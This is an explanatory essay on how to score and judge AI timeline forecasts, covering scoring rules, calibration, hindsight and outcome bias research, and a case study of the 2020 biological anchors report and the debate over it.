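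The difference between A's and B's logarithmic scores is 0.58 bits, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio, 1.5. As Gneiting and Raftery explain, the statistician I. J. Good noticed this link in 1952 and called the logarithm of the ratio the "weight of evidence". Graders can therefore add up each forecaster's logarithmic scores, and the difference between the totals shows how strongly the whole series favours one of them.

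Suppose A and B forecast many independent events, each with a true probability of 10%. A always says 10% and B always says 40%. A gains 0.58 bits on B when an event doesn't happen, which is nine times in ten, and loses 2 bits when it does. On average she gains 0.9 × 0.58 − 0.1 × 2, or about 0.33 bits per question. Odds of 20 to 1 in her favor correspond to 4.3 bits, so it takes about 13 questions to reach them.

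That is only an average. With 13 questions, there is a 13% chance that three or more of the events happen, which would put B slightly ahead even though A is exactly right. In the long run, A will win whenever the true rate is below about 23% (25% under the Brier score), even if it is not 10%.

Thirteen questions about AI would usually yield less evidence than this because their answers depend on each other. A new training method may let AI pass a dozen benchmarks in the same year, and a collapse in investment may keep it from passing any. Suppose A and B also gave 10% and 40% to a second event, that AI would double the growth rate of the world economy by the end of 2030. Neither event happens. Treating the questions as independent gives a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 for A. But both forecasters may think that AI is unlikely to double growth without AGI. If they had learned that AGI hadn't arrived,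 A might have cut her second forecast to 1% and B his to 10%. The second question then multiplies the ratio by only 0.99/0.90 = 1.1, and the total is 1.65.

The correct method is to multiply the probabilities each forecaster gave to each outcome, given the earlier outcomes. Forecasters rarely publish those conditional probabilities, so graders often have to guess them. Graders can at least avoid counting a dozen forecasts about the same year of AI progress as a dozen independent tests.

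### Calibration and resolution

A long series of forecasts can show whether forecasters are calibrated, which a single outcome cannot. Forecasters are calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time, events they give a 40% chance happen about 40% of the time, and so on. Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by the probability given. When forecasters gave rain a chance of 80% or more, it rained only half the time. When they gave it a chance between 40% and 59%, it rained 29% of the time.

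Those forecasts were badly calibrated but still useful, because it rained more often when the forecasters said rain was more likely. This ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones is called resolution. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can repair calibration but can't improve resolution. A reader of Brier's forecasts could learn to interpret "80% or more" as 50%, but no adjustment would help with a forecaster who gave every day the same chance of rain.

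Siegert's *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* gives a short derivation of a formula that separates calibration from resolution. The average Brier score equals a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for resolution, plus a term for how uncertain the events were. We can illustrate this by adding forecaster C to the earlier example, in which ten events happen across a hundred questions. She can pick out twenty questions where the event is more likely. She gives those 30%, and six of the events happen. She gives the other eighty 5%, and four happen.

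| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration penalty | Resolution credit | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| B | 40% on all 100 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| C | 30% on 20, 5% on 80 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

A is perfectly calibrated, but she could have written her forecasts without reading the questions if she knew that about one in ten such events happens. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) also notes that calibration isn't difficult if the forecasts don't have to be informative. A forecaster who advertises good calibration on AI questions may know a lot about AI, or may only know how often predictions of that type come true.

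The uncertainty term also explains why a Brier score means little unless the reader knows which questions it covers. If only one event in a hundred happens, someone who gives every event 1% will score about 0.01 without any insight into which events will happen. Gneiting and Raftery therefore advise comparing forecasters directly only when they have answered exactly the same questions.

Good calibration on this year's questions may not carry over to questions about 2050. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* points out that long-range forecasters get few chances to make a prediction, check it and improve. They may also rely on habits that worked on short-term questions, such as expecting slower change than other people do, in a period when those habits no longer work.

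### Scoring a timeline before the event arrives

A and B presumably have views about dates other than 2030, but their whole timelines are hard to score before AGI arrives because the arrival date is unknown. Medical statisticians face the same difficulty when a study ends while some patients are still alive, since they know only that those patients will die later than the end of the study. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues, 2026) describes the general solution, which is to grade a forecast only on what observers know so far. For the logarithmic score, this means taking minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the event not having happened yet.

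Graders can calculate this ratio on any date. Suppose A's timeline put 4% on AGI arriving by the end of 2028 and B's put 20%. If there is no AGI by then, the ratio is 0.96/0.80 = 1.2 in A's favour. If there is still none two years later, the ratio rises to 1.5, because the extra two years multiply it by 1.25. Someone who checks the timelines every month therefore ends up with the same evidence as someone who checks once at the end, unless they count the earlier months again at each check.

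An interim score tests only the part of the timeline that has already passed. A fourth forecaster might also give 40% by 2030 but put the rest of her probability after 2100, while B puts his in the 2030s and 2040s. The two would have the same score in 2031 despite disagreeing about the years that follow.

The median is even less informative than this at an early check. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows that graders can properly score medians before every event has happened if they treat any date beyond the cut-off as the cut-off itself. It also shows that no such method exists for a forecaster's average date, because the average depends on how distant the late dates are. Suppose B's median is 2033 and A's is 2055. At the end of 2030, both medians count as "after 2030" and neither forecaster is penalised, although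 the probabilities of 10% and 40% can already be told apart slightly.

Comparing medians also makes the disagreement sound larger than it is. A's and B's medians are 22 years apart, but A thinks AGI has a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and B thinks it has a 40% chance.

Both forecasters expected no AGI by then, and seeing none moves a neutral reader only to 60:40. People with the same median can also disagree about earlier dates. Of two people with a median of 2040, one might give AGI by 2030 a 2% chance and the other 30%, and they should be making very different plans.

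A forecaster's median date also moves later if time passes and the event has not happened. Suppose B spread his remaining 60% evenly over the fifteen years from 2031 to 2045, at 4% a year. His original median falls in the middle of 2033. If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2030, he has to drop the 40% he placed on earlier dates and scale up the remaining 60% to 100%. His median is then the middle of 2038, five years later than before, although he has learned only that AGI has not yet arrived. A forecaster whom critics ridicule for postponing the date may therefore have updated correctly.

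Once AGI arrives, graders can score the whole timeline, but they have to decide whether near misses deserve credit. *Scoring Rules Education* reports a proof that, with more than two possible outcomes, the logarithmic score is the only proper score that depends solely on the probability given to what happened. If AGI arrives in 2032, two forecasters who gave that year 4% get the same logarithmic score, even if one put most of her probability on 2031 and the other put most of his on the 2080s. The continuous ranked probability score in effect adds up the Brier scores for "by 2027", "by 2028" and so on for every date, so the forecaster who expected 2031 would get a better score.

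### Thirty per cent does not mean no

People often grade a probability as if it were a yes or a no. They read anything below 50% as "it will not happen" and call the forecaster wrong if it does. Gneiting and Raftery discuss a score of this type, which gives a point if the outcome the forecaster thought most likely occurs and nothing otherwise. Forecasters can't raise their expected score by lying, but they can exaggerate without lowering it. A forecaster who believes 30% gets the same score whether she says 30%, 1% or 49%.

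Someone who gives 30% to each of ten independent events expects about three of them to happen, and there is a 97% chance that at least one will. A critic who reads every 30% as a "no" will almost certainly find a mistake in the list, even if all ten forecasts are perfect. The same reading can also make a bad forecaster look no worse than a better one. Suppose one person gave an event 30%, another gave it 3%, and it happened. On the yes-or-no reading both were wrong, but the outcome favours the first by 10 to 1.

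A forecaster can also misuse the distinction. "I only said 30%" is a fair reply to one surprise, but not if she gave 30% to each of ten independent events and all ten happened. If her probabilities were accurate, the chance of that was about one in 170,000.

A single outcome can favour one probability over another, sometimes very strongly, but it can't establish which one was correct. AGI can fail to arrive by 2030 whether its chance was 10%, 40% or 80%. The common objection to judging forecasts in hindsight, that one outcome gives no information about a probability, is therefore only partly right.

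If a fifth forecaster had given AGI a 99% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and it didn't arrive, the ratio between A and this forecaster would be 0.90/0.01 = 90. A reader who had trusted the two equally would then put about 99% of their trust in A. That one outcome would be enough to show that something was wrong with the 99% forecast. The ratio can also be large when both forecasters thought an event unlikely. If one gives it 1%, the other gives it 40%, and it happens, the ratio is 40.

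The objection is much closer to the truth when an improbable event fails to happen. Even a rival who had ruled out AGI completely would gain a factor of only 1/0.9 = 1.11 over A and 1/0.6 = 1.67 over B. So someone who gave a disaster a 10% chance loses very little credibility when it doesn't happen, and anyone who mocks her for it is concluding more than the outcome supports.

### Where scoring stops working

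A forecast can be scored only if it gives a probability and has a clear outcome, and many claims about AI have neither. Making them precise takes a surprising amount of work. *Hurdles* reports that its writer and his colleagues defined a "leading lab" as one that had, within the past two years, trained a model using at least a hundredth of the computing power of the largest training run up to that time. Graders need good records of the largest runs to apply this definition, and companies may stop publishing them. *Hurdles* suggests asking several overlapping questions and combining the answers, but this takes more effort, and some concepts, such as "disempowering humanity", remain ambiguous anyway.

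Other questions are clear but are answered too late to be useful. People can instead ask what another group of forecasters will say in a year, but then they are grading predictions of opinion. Proper scores also assume that a point is worth the same to the forecaster whatever happens. *Hurdles* gives the example of a paid question on whether AI will bring unimaginable wealth. If it does, the prize will be worth little to the winner, so forecasters have a reason to lean towards "no". The problem is worse for questions about human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the prize.

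Forecasts of recurring catastrophes are easier to score than *Hurdles* implies. A forecaster who correctly gives a pandemic a 2% chance each year trails a rival who says 0.1% only until a pandemic comes. After fifty years without one, the rival is ahead, having given that record 2.6 times the probability she did. If a pandemic strikes the next year, she gains a factor of 20 and leads by nearly 8 to 1.

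If a catastrophe killed everyone, no one would be left to compare forecasters' scores. Whenever scores can be compared, then, a forecaster who gave it a 2% chance each year will be behind one who gave it 0.1%, whether or not she was right. After ten years without the catastrophe, though, the probability she gave to that outcome is lower than the other forecaster's by a factor of only 1.2.

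## Hindsight bias and the standard of what could have been known

A score compares a forecast with what happened, but it doesn't show whether the forecaster reasoned well. To judge the reasoning, a critic has to consider the evidence and arguments available when the forecaster made the prediction. This is called the ex ante standard. Forecasters who turned out wrong often appeal to it, arguing that critics who know the outcome misjudge the earlier evidence and so reach unreliable verdicts. Psychologists have been testing for fifty years whether knowing the outcome distorts people's judgment in this way.

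### What knowing the outcome does to readers

Baruch Fischhoff described the classic experiments in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003). He gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group read only the account. Four other groups also read a sentence saying how the war had ended, but each was given a different ending, so three of the four were false. All the students then estimated how probable each ending had been, based on the account.

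Students who didn't know how the war ended gave a British victory, the actual outcome, an average probability of 34%. Those who had read that the British won gave it 57%. Students who didn't know the ending gave a Gurkha victory 21%, while those who believed the Gurkhas had won gave it 38%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. Reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all of them, by an average of 10.8 percentage points, and roughly doubled its odds. The odds tended to rise most for unlikely outcomes.

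The ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated its relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it 4.1. Someone looking back after a leap in AI progress can similarly find the graph that pointed to it and forget those that didn't.

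Fischhoff hadn't told these students to ignore the ending, so they may simply have learned from it. He therefore asked 80 others to answer as if they didn't know what had happened. They still rated the reported outcomes 9.2 points higher. In a third experiment, students guessed what other students who didn't know the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who didn't. A critic who says that any competent forecaster would have seen something coming is also guessing what someone who didn't know the outcome would have thought, and probably makes the same error.

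People also misremember their own forecasts. For *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes for each of President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trips, they unexpectedly asked the students to recall their estimates. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. The share was 67% when the two questionnaires were two weeks apart and 84% when they were several months apart.

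According to the students' later reports, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance of happening did happen. Yet almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Forecasters who misremember their predictions this way will see little reason to improve.

The distortion was much weaker for events that had not happened. Only 57% of students tended to remember these as less likely than they had originally said, a result that could easily be due to chance. Many disputed AI forecasts concern events that haven't happened, so critics of those forecasts may be less prone to the bias. But Fischhoff and Beyth point out that Nixon's trips were notable for what failed to happen, which may have made the non-events unusually memorable.

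An average of 11 points is too small to justify the claim in the forum essay *Hindsight bias* that people who know the answer "vastly overestimate" how predictable it was. Guilbault and colleagues' 2004 meta-analysis of 95 studies put the average effect at about 0.4 standard deviations, which is usually considered small to moderate. Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments have had mixed results. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, by the open-science group FORRT, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.6 standard deviations, and two failures. A study can miss a real effect, especially if it has few participants, but the failures are a reason not to assume that every critic has the bias.

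### Good decisions with bad outcomes

Hindsight bias makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. Outcome bias changes how people judge the decision itself, even when they know exactly how likely each outcome was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, separated the two by telling people the probabilities.

One of their cases was a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the quality of the thinking behind this decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their ratings averaged 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

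Seven of the last eight students said afterwards that the outcome shouldn't count, and the other was unsure. Four of the eight also said they had ignored the outcome, but all four had rated the successful decisions higher.

Even the outcome of a rejected option can affect how people rate a decision. In another experiment, a man could take $200 or an 80% chance of $300. Students rated his decision to take the $200 at 15.1 on a scale from −30 to 30 if the gamble would have lost, and at 9.3 if it would have won.

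In their most revealing experiment, Baron and Hershey tested whom people trust. They asked students to imagine a classmate drawing cards for both of them, with each red card winning each of them $20. One deck was half red, and the other had an unknown mix of red and black. In one version, the classmate drew from the unknown deck, put the card back and switched to the half-red deck for the second draw. Switching was sensible if the first card was black but a mistake if it was red, because a red card suggests that the unknown deck has more red cards than black.

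Of 29 students who read that the classmate had won both draws, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of 29 who read that the classmate had lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing. The students put more trust in the classmate who had made the worse decision. Readers who start following an AI forecaster after one spectacular success may be doing the same.

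Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the medical experiment online with 692 people and found the bias again (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Their result is much stronger evidence than the original experiment, which had twenty students.

### A flood in Duluth

Courts often have to judge in hindsight whether someone took reasonable care. In American negligence law, a common test compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it might have prevented multiplied by the probability of that harm. Jurors are supposed to use the probability as it looked before the accident.

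Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested whether people can judge a decision by what could have been known when it was made. They played 76 Stanford students a half-hour recording with slides about a drawbridge in Duluth. In winter, ice or debris could get caught under the bridge and cause a flood. An operator to raise the bridge would cost $100,000 a year, and a flood would cost $1 million, so the operator was worth hiring if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%.

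Some students heard testimony as members of a planning committee before any flood, and six of the 25 voted to hire the operator. Others heard nearly the same testimony as jurors after a flood, with instructions to consider only what the city could have known when it made its decision. Of these 26 jurors, 15 held the city liable for not hiring the operator, although three-quarters of the committee had made the same choice as the city.

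Hindsight bias may not explain the whole difference, because a trial invites people to assign blame in a way that a planning meeting does not. Kamin and Rachlinski also suggest that the committee may have been the group that erred, since people may underestimate dangers that have not yet occurred. Nobody knows the true chance of a flood in an invented city. The same difficulty arises with AI. If most people were complacent before an event, hindsight may move critics closer to the probability the evidence supported.

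The judge reminded a third group of jurors that hindsight is always 20/20 and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. These instructions made almost no difference, as 14 out of 25 jurors held the city liable.

In the earlier research that Kamin and Rachlinski review, psychologists also failed to remove hindsight bias by urging people to try harder, rewarding unbiased answers or warning them about it. Making people state reasons why other outcomes might have occurred reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The jurors in Duluth had only been asked to imagine other outcomes, which may be why this didn't help. In *I Knew It All Along*, Conklin (2022) is more hopeful about warning jurors and calls his own instruction promising.

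Before publishing, critics of a failed AI forecast could write the best case for it using only documents that predate the outcome. It would be better still to give the forecast to expert graders who don't know what happened, but they are hard to find when the outcome involves something as well known as ChatGPT.

### Is it unfair to judge in hindsight?

A forecaster's reasoning should be judged ex ante, by the evidence available when she made the forecast. She can't use evidence that doesn't exist yet, and criticizing her for not having it doesn't teach anyone to reason better. But the available evidence includes what she could have known as well as what she did know. If she never looked at data that anyone could have downloaded, she can't defend herself by saying she was unaware of it.

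The experiments support the claim that knowing the outcome distorts people's view of the evidence, at least on average. Almost 30% of Fischhoff's students who knew an outcome gave it a probability no higher than the average given by those who did not. The students were also judging an unfamiliar event from only a short passage. A critic who has followed AI for a decade and saved her notes might do better, or she might be more attached to the belief that she was right all along.

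A critic who knows the outcome can still give a useful verdict, because readers can partly correct for a bias if they know its direction and rough size. Suppose she says that the evidence available in 2020 supported a 60% chance of some event, and the event happened. Fischhoff found that knowing an outcome roughly doubled the odds people assigned to it, so a reader might halve the critic's odds, which gives 43%. This correction is crude, but it is more sensible than ignoring her. If she shows that the forecaster made an arithmetic error, her bias is irrelevant because anyone can check the sum.

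In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that a rational person usually may, and sometimes must, change her view of the old evidence after learning the outcome. In his example, a juror has to judge how probable a derailment was on a dangerous stretch of railway. Even if she assesses the evidence correctly, she can't be certain that she has. Learning that a train did derail suggests that if she made a mistake, she probably put the chance too low.

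Suppose a reader studies an old forecast without knowing the outcome and can't decide whether the evidence supported a probability of 20% or 60%. She finds both equally plausible, so her estimate is 40%. Then she learns that the event happened. If the evidence was a reliable guide, the event was three times as likely on the 60% reading, so she should now give that reading a 75% chance. Her estimate rises to 50%, which is about as large a shift as Fischhoff found in his students' estimates, but it involves no bias.

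How much an outcome should change someone's view of the earlier evidence depends on how hard that evidence was to interpret. If a reader was unsure only whether the evidence supported a 35% or a 45% chance of an event, and the event then occurred, her estimate of what the evidence supported should rise by less than one point. If she was 95% sure that it supported 20% rather than 60%, she should still be 86% sure afterwards. Evidence about AI is often very hard to interpret, because people disagree about how to weigh trends in computing power against surveys of experts. Critics can therefore reasonably revise their opinion of the old evidence after one outcome, but that outcome doesn't justify saying the right forecast was obvious.

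Fischhoff partly anticipated this argument by granting that some of the change could be legitimate learning. He and Beyth gave the example of an urn containing an unknown mix of red and blue balls. If two of the first four balls drawn are blue and the fifth is blue, the estimated chance of drawing blue next should rise above 50%. But a forecaster who said 50% before the fifth draw had still read the evidence correctly.

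Hedden's argument is less effective against outcome bias. Baron and Hershey told their students that 8% of patients die, so the man's death gave them no reason to think the operation was riskier than it had seemed. The students had no good reason to doubt the figure, though some may have done so. *Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias*, a reply to Hedden, argues that the researchers he criticises often already recognise his principles and use them in their explanations.

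The essay *Only Fools Avoid Hindsight Bias* argues that people who are unsure what they used to think can reasonably revise their estimate of it after learning the outcome. A reader objected that later events can't change what someone used to think. Both have a point. Someone who has usually been right can sensibly guess that she expected what happened, but her guess is much weaker evidence than a dated note. When forecasters publish their probabilities, no one has to rely on memory to establish what they predicted.

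The legal article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that courts decide in a "scattershot fashion" whether an outcome can count as evidence about the quality of a decision. People who argue about AI forecasts are no more consistent, and many cite outcomes against their opponents but defend their allies by what could have been known at the time.

### Inaccurate, badly reasoned or blameworthy

Critics often fail to distinguish three verdicts that need different evidence. One is that a forecast was inaccurate, which requires only a clear forecast and a known outcome. Suppose a forecaster said in 2020 that AI had a 5% chance of passing a certain exam by 2025, and it passed. Her forecast scores badly regardless of the evidence available in 2020. Hindsight bias is no defence, because it doesn't affect a published number.

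Critics need her data and her argument to show that she reasoned badly. They might find that she extended a trend from three exam results when twenty were available, or that she left out the effect of better training methods. The outcome gives them a reason to look, and by Hedden's argument it slightly raises the chance that they will find a flaw. Baron and Hershey note that governments rarely set up commissions of inquiry into policies that turn out well. Skipping these inquiries saves effort, but careless methods can then stay in use if they happen to give the right answer.

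Blame depends on what the forecaster owed the people who relied on her and whether she could have done better. A consultant who sells a careless guess to a government deserves more blame than someone who posts the same guess on a blog. A forecaster can also deserve blame for an accurate forecast if she invented the data behind it.

In 2012 an Italian court sentenced six scientists and a former official to six years in prison for manslaughter, after an earthquake killed about 300 people in L'Aquila. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (2016) presents the verdict as a likely case of hindsight bias, since the group could not have known that the earthquake was coming. But the prosecutors mainly accused them of reassuring the public without good reason, which experts can do even if nobody can predict earthquakes. An appeal court cleared the scientists in 2014. The case shows why a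 forecaster's critics should say exactly what she did wrong, since "she failed to see it coming" could mean that she didn't predict the event or that she reassured people without good reason.

### Criticism that came before the outcome

A critic who publishes before the outcome can't be influenced by it. If she identified a real flaw, she proved that someone could see it with the evidence available at the time. A critic who points out the same flaw afterwards may be right that it was visible earlier, but he has to show this separately. Early criticism also bears on blame, because the forecaster had a chance to answer it, and ignoring a specific published objection is worse than missing a flaw that nobody had noticed.

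Early critics can still be right by luck. If twenty people attack a forecast for twenty different reasons, one of them may well seem prescient. A critic who said only that the date was too late had perhaps an even chance of being right. A critic who said that the forecast underestimated improvements in training methods deserves much more credit if this turned out to be the source of the error. Graders should also count each critic's failed criticisms, which people are less likely to remember.

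Later criticism can be just as good if it relies on things anyone can check, such as a calculation or a dated document. The timing matters most when a critic claims the mistake was obvious, because hindsight makes mistakes look more obvious than they were. Yudkowsky attacked the biological anchors report in 2021, a year before ChatGPT came out, so nobody can dismiss his criticism as hindsight, whether or not it was right.

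## Was the 2020 biological anchors forecast a foreseeable mistake?

The biological anchors report, published in 2020 by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave a median of about 2050 for transformative AI. It is a good test of the ex ante standard because Cotra published her assumptions and critics attacked them before anyone knew how they would turn out. By early 2026, most estimates for AGI ran from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and critics were citing the report as an example of a forecast that was far too late. Some of them say the error was already obvious in 2020.

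### From the brain to a date

Cotra asked when somebody could afford to train an AI that matched the human brain. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) explains Cotra's method. She began with her colleague Joe Carlsmith's estimate that the brain performs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP a second (a FLOP is a single step of arithmetic), and guessed that an equally capable AI would need about 10¹⁶.

Training such an AI takes far more computation than running it, and nobody knew how much more. Cotra therefore used six estimates, the "anchors". Three extrapolated from existing neural networks and differed in their "horizon", the time an AI has to wait to learn whether an action worked. This is a second for a slot machine and may be ten years for starting a company. The other three came from biology.

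| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood and adolescence | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All animal brains in evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Size of the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |

As Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, Cotra kept the remaining 10% for the possibility that all the anchors were much too low.

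In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected three trends to make this affordable. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two to three years, and hardware prices would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. For each anchor, she worked out when somebody would be willing to pay for the computation. Combining the anchors gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, summarised her 2020 result as roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050.

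### Which inputs were wrong

In February 2026, Alexander compared these inputs with what had happened since, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. He drew on a report card by John Crox, who had used Epoch AI's data to check Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model. Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices were close, which is impressive because a billion-dollar training run sounded absurd when OpenAI itself had been founded on a billion dollars. She did not allow for companies making their training runs longer. Her largest error was estimating algorithmic progress at about 30% a year. Epoch's estimate was about 200%, meaning the same computation achieved three times as much each year.

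Differences in annual growth rates compound. Alexander puts the gap AI had to close at about twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Cotra's long-run rates for spending, prices and algorithms multiply to about 2.4 times a year, which would close the gap in about 32 years. Epoch's figures were 3.6 times a year for physical computing power and 3.0 for algorithms, or 10.7 combined, allowing for rounding, which would close it in about 12 years. Counting from 2020, the first rate leads to 2052 and the second to 2032.

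According to Alexander's review, Cotra and Davidson expected total growth of 3.6 times a year. That would make the wait 22 years, but the review also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical computing power, so the two figures may have been mixed up.

He concludes that one bad parameter can ruin a whole forecast. Correcting algorithmic progress alone cuts the wait from 32 years to 16, but correcting only physical computing power, and keeping Cotra's 30% for algorithmic progress, cuts it to 18. The example is a little unfair to her on computing power, because she expected spending to grow much faster before 2025 than afterwards, but algorithms still explain only part of the gap.

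Cotra's main source on how quickly algorithms improve was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that by 2019 researchers could match the performance of AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, with 44 times less computation, so the computation needed had halved about every sixteen months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two to three years. She reasoned that researchers can improve quickly on a narrow benchmark that they are all aiming at, whereas nobody could yet aim directly at a transformative AI. According to Alexander, later research showed that progress is slower on easy tasks like AlexNet's, where people have already found the simple improvements.

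If she had kept the sixteen months, the wait in the example would have been 24 years. Her other source, a 2013 survey of six fields by Katja Grace, suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Even 13 months gives only 1.9 times a year, so neither source supported a factor of three. A careful forecaster in 2020 could have been less wrong, but would have needed luck or inside knowledge to get the rate right.

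Cotra could have been less certain, though. She wrote that she had done "very little research" on algorithmic progress and had spent less time on it than on any other main part of the model. She also expected many readers to want to change her adjustment. But her model treated the rate of progress as a single number. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, said that this made the forecast overconfident. He also correctly expected faster algorithmic progress, with two more years of data. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things", and mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside.

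Testing the model did not necessarily reveal the problem. In 2022 Alexander tried faster algorithmic progress, but also slower hardware progress, lower maximum spending and different weights. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he remarked that his changes didn't do much. They had partly cancelled out, which made the forecast look more robust than it was.

### How good is the later estimate?

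A critic who calls 30% a mistake is comparing it with another estimate, and researchers still disagree about the true rate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that put algorithmic progress at roughly two to six times a year, well above Cotra's 30%. Combined with Epoch's figure for physical computing power, this range gives a wait of 9 to 14 years in the example.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that the gains from better algorithms depend heavily on how much computation a developer uses. It accounts for a gain of about 3,360-fold in language models over a decade, or 2.3 times a year, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold, or 2.7 times a year. For very small models, the gain could be only twentyfold over the decade, or about 35% a year, which is close to Cotra's figure. Her rate may therefore have been roughly right for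 small models but far too low for the giant ones her forecast was about.

In the same analysis, 72% of the gains at 2023 scales (measured in logarithms) come from a single change, the switch from an older type of neural network to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer dates from 2017, so it was already available when Cotra wrote. Everything else contributed about a tenfold gain. Progress in such large jumps is hard to express as a yearly rate, and nobody in 2020 could have assumed that the next decade would bring another jump of the same size.

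Researchers also have to choose what to measure. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) distinguishes between the fall in computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability and the rise in ability for a fixed amount of computation. Cotra's forecast used the first. There is good evidence that 30% a year was too low for the largest models, but it doesn't establish that 200% was right.

### Yudkowsky's critique and Karnofsky's reply

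Yudkowsky attacked the whole approach in December 2021 in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with earlier forecasters and with Open Philanthropy. One of the forecasters is the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in 1988 that AI would match humans around 2010, once supercomputers could do as many operations a second as he thought the brain did. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but human-level AI did not follow.

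Yudkowsky thinks biological comparisons fail because a computer uses computation very differently from a brain. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI by asking when computers will have 20 watts available. In his view, when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power people have, how much they know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can graph the available computing power, but they know very little about the other two factors.

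He also said that the error had a predictable direction. Researchers constantly look for methods that need less computation, so the most efficient way of building AGI by 2040 would probably be one that Cotra had not imagined. Her allowance for better algorithms didn't satisfy him. He argued that if computation needs halve only every two years or so, researchers using only methods from before the Transformer should have been able to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with about twice its computation, which he plainly did not believe. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* later gave him some support. It estimates that switching to the Transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of about 350 at 2023 scales, though by less for a model as small as GPT-2.

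Yudkowsky also objected to the date itself. Cotra's median exactly matched "Platt's law", a half-joking rule that AI forecasters always put strong AI thirty years away. He suggested that "tunable" parameters such as algorithmic progress had helped her arrive at such a respectable number.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that Yudkowsky had misread the report. Cotra argued that once people could afford one expensive route to transformative AI, somebody would probably have taken either that route or a cheaper one. She did not assume that they would build it with the methods of 2020. Karnofsky therefore treated her date as a "soft upper bound", a time by which transformative AI would probably have arrived.

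Readers who took 2050 as Cotra's median were reading her correctly. Karnofsky also quotes her advice to treat her probabilities as "a rough central estimate", because other considerations might push the date later. An early arrival wouldn't count against the forecast if 2050 were an upper bound, but defenders can't now reinterpret it as one just because it looks late.

Karnofsky was more convincing on Platt's law. He thought a trend line through past forecasts would not closely match the thirty-year rule. His own median was about 2060, and he knew several people who had used the report and reached medians of fifteen years or less. He even thought Moravec's 1988 forecast looked impressive compared with the common view that AI was nowhere near. If transformative AI arrives in the 2030s, "a few decades" will have been a good answer for a long time. There is reason to be suspicious of a forecast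 that gives the same date as people who were wrong, but the match doesn't identify an error.

Yudkowsky and Karnofsky can each claim some success. Yudkowsky said the forecast's date was too late, and most people in the debate now agree. But he also suspected that scaling up the GPT design would stall "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". Karnofsky expected something not too different from that design to be a strong contender, which has held up better. Yudkowsky had also argued that AGI would come before 2050, either because deep learning worked quickly or because someone found a better method first. Alexander credits him with this reasoning and thinks the first possibility is coming true.

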